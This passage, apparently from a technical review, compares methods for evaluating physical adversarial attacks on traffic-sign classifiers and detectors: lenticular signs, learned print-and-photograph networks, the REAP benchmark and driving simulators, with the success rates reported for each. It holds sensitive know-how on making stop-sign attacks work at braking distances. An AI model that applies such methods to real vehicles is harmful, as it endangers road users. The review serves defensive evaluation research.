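Sitawarin and colleagues photographed three lenticular signs indoors from 1.9 metres away, at vertical angles of 8°, 25° and 33°. The classifier gave the label of the visible picture every time, with a confidence of 1.0. For the attack to work with their lens, the driver's and the camera's viewing angles had to differ by 12.5° to 25°, which would be hard to achieve on a road. If a camera is half a metre above or below the driver's eyes and the sign is roughly level with them, the difference reaches 12.5° only about 2.3 metres from the sign. At 10 metres it is less than 3°, so the attacker would need a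 lens that switches pictures over a much narrower angle.

### What people would notice

SPAS also doesn't measure how visible an attack is to people. An attacker could get a high score by covering a stop sign with a real speed limit sign, but any driver would read the new sign too.

Sitawarin and colleagues report the L1 norm as a separate measure of visibility. The norm is the same for a faint tint across the whole sign as for a small, bright spot with the same total change. They acknowledge the best measure is an open question and recommend studies with human viewers. They report no norm for custom signs.

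### Learning the print-and-photograph step

A model trained on real photographs can replace some of the missing stages. In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (2019), Jan, Messou and colleagues printed 200 ImageNet pictures, photographed them with a phone, and trained an image-to-image network on the pairs. Given a new picture, the network predicts what a photograph of its print would look like. The researchers then used EOT to add an adversarial pattern to the predicted photograph.

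They tested the method on 102 other pictures. The target class for each picture was the label the classifier considered least likely. The table gives the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class when the camera was directly in front of the print. The last three rows are versions of their own method.

| Method | Digital files | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack without transformations | 100% | 0% |
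| RP2 | 100% | 55% |
| EOT | 100% | 78% |
| Predicted photograph, pix2pix network | 100% | 91% |
| Predicted photograph, CycleGAN network | 100% | 85% |
| Real photograph in place of the prediction | 100% | 84% |

All six methods succeeded on every digital file, so the digital results did not show which was best. The pix2pix version's advantage over EOT grew when the camera moved to the side. At 45°, it still succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for EOT. It reached 90 percent with a different phone and 97 percent with a sharper laser printer. Three other classifiers assigned only 35 to 54 percent of the photographs to the target class.

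These gains do not prove that the network predicts photographs accurately. If accuracy were the reason for them, starting from a real photograph should have worked best, but it did slightly worse than pix2pix. That 7-point difference could be chance, since its standard error is about 4.6. CycleGAN's pictures looked more like real photographs than pix2pix's, by a measure of perceived difference, but produced weaker attacks. Jan and colleagues suggest that the networks' distortions make the attack easier by removing features of the original picture.

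Structural similarity is a measure that equals 1 for identical pictures. The similarity between pix2pix's predictions and real photographs rose from 0.37 with 50 training pairs to 0.45 with 200, and hardly improved with more. In a separate test on 30 pictures, the similarity between the original files and photographs of their prints was 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different pictures, but by this measure the unprocessed file may resemble the photograph more than the prediction does.

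A SPAS test could include the network by passing each adversarial image through it before applying the random transformations. This would require only about 200 prints and photographs for each combination of printer and camera. However, Jan and colleagues took all their photographs in normal indoor light, so the network's training data includes no examples of sun, rain or a moving car.

### Fitting the simulation to real photographs of signs

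Another approach keeps the real scene and simulates only the attacker's sticker. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built *REAP*, a benchmark of 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. They estimated each sign's perspective and lighting from the photograph, so a program can draw any digital patch onto the sign with matching perspective and lighting. Because the benchmark tests object detectors, it includes the detection step that SPAS skips.

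To match the lighting on the sign, the program multiplies each pixel value in the patch by α and adds β. It sets β to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and α to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.2 and 0.5 on a shaded sign, black in the patch becomes 0.2 and white becomes 0.5, so the patch loses 70 percent of its contrast. Adding a constant, as SPAS does, would leave the contrast unchanged except where values are clipped.

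Hingun and colleagues checked this rendering against 44 pairs of photographs, showing 11 real signs in four settings with and without a printed patch. The error in the position of the patch's corners was 1.13 with the full perspective change, compared with 1.72 when the program only moved and scaled the patch. The typical error in pixel values was 0.11. If those values run from 0 to 1, the error is nearly as large as the brightness setting of 0.15 in DARTS, so the colours are far from exact. The check compared only positions and colours, so it does not show that a detector gives the same label to the rendered and printed patches.

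For comparison, they ran a simpler test of the kind common in earlier studies, with one drawing of each sign pasted onto street photographs and rotated by up to 15°. An attack succeeded if the detector missed or mislabeled the sign. The table shows the results for a 10-by-10-inch patch, with a version of REAP that groups signs by shape and size.

| Detector | Drawn signs | REAP |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
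| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |

The simpler test roughly doubled the apparent threat and did not predict which types of sign were easiest to attack. However, Hingun and colleagues optimised separate patches for each test, so the comparison does not show how the same patch would score in both.

Lighting affected attack success more than geometry did. Without the lighting adjustment, attack success rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. In the DARTS tuning runs, perspective mattered far more than brightness, but those runs changed how Sitawarin and colleagues made the attacks, not how they scored them. The runs also never reduced contrast, which may be why brightness seemed unimportant.

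The realism takes a lot of manual work, as Hingun and colleagues checked every automatic annotation and corrected the wrong ones by hand. The benchmark also fixes each sign's angle, distance and light, so a researcher cannot turn a sign a little further to see when an attack fails. Because it treats each sign as a separate still image, it cannot show whether failures would cluster as a vehicle approaches a sign.

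### Driving simulators

Three-dimensional simulators can model a car's whole approach to an object and the decision the car makes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, combined a simulator with real footage. They printed published attacks meant to hide stop signs and filmed them in nine distance ranges, from 4 to 45 metres. They calculated how often a detector missed the sign in each range and made the simulator drop detections at that rate. The simulated car also had object tracking, route planning and speed control.

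No attack made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, although the strongest had a success rate of 71.2 percent against its detector. Each attack was tested ten times at each speed, and zero violations in 30 runs is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 10 percent. The attacks failed to cause violations because of the distances at which they worked. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and one attack still left the sign detectable in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter for braking, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points.

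The figure of 71.2 percent is misleading because a clean sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4 percent by the same calculation. The rate equals 100 percent minus the average detection rate over the nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, found no clean signs beyond 20 metres. The simulation also drops detections at random within each range, but real misses tend to come in runs, which could make the tracker lose a sign more easily than the simulation suggests. The method still requires someone to print and film every attack.

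A fully virtual test avoids that work. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark for physical attacks on object detectors, describes earlier test sets made with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A researcher can place the camera and the sign anywhere and repeat the same approach, changing one condition at a time. But Hingun and colleagues point out that building varied scenes is laborious and sacrifices realism. *REAP* (2026), a paper on automated parking unrelated to the sign benchmark, likewise finds that CARLA's computer-made objects look noticeably different from real ones.

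Newer simulators rebuild real places from camera images using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. *Real2Sim* (2026) combines this with simulated physics and lets users edit driving scenes. Such a simulator could show adversarial signs with realistic backgrounds and shadows as a vehicle continuously approaches them, but testers would first have to record and reconstruct each place.

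A simulated scene that looks real to a person may still blur or recolour the fine pattern an attack depends on. One could check this directly by filming a printed adversarial sign, rebuilding the same street digitally without it, inserting the digital version of the sign, and comparing the classifier's labels frame by frame. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that physical attacks are still evaluated in limited ways even though their design has advanced, and calls for systematic tests in realistic scenes.
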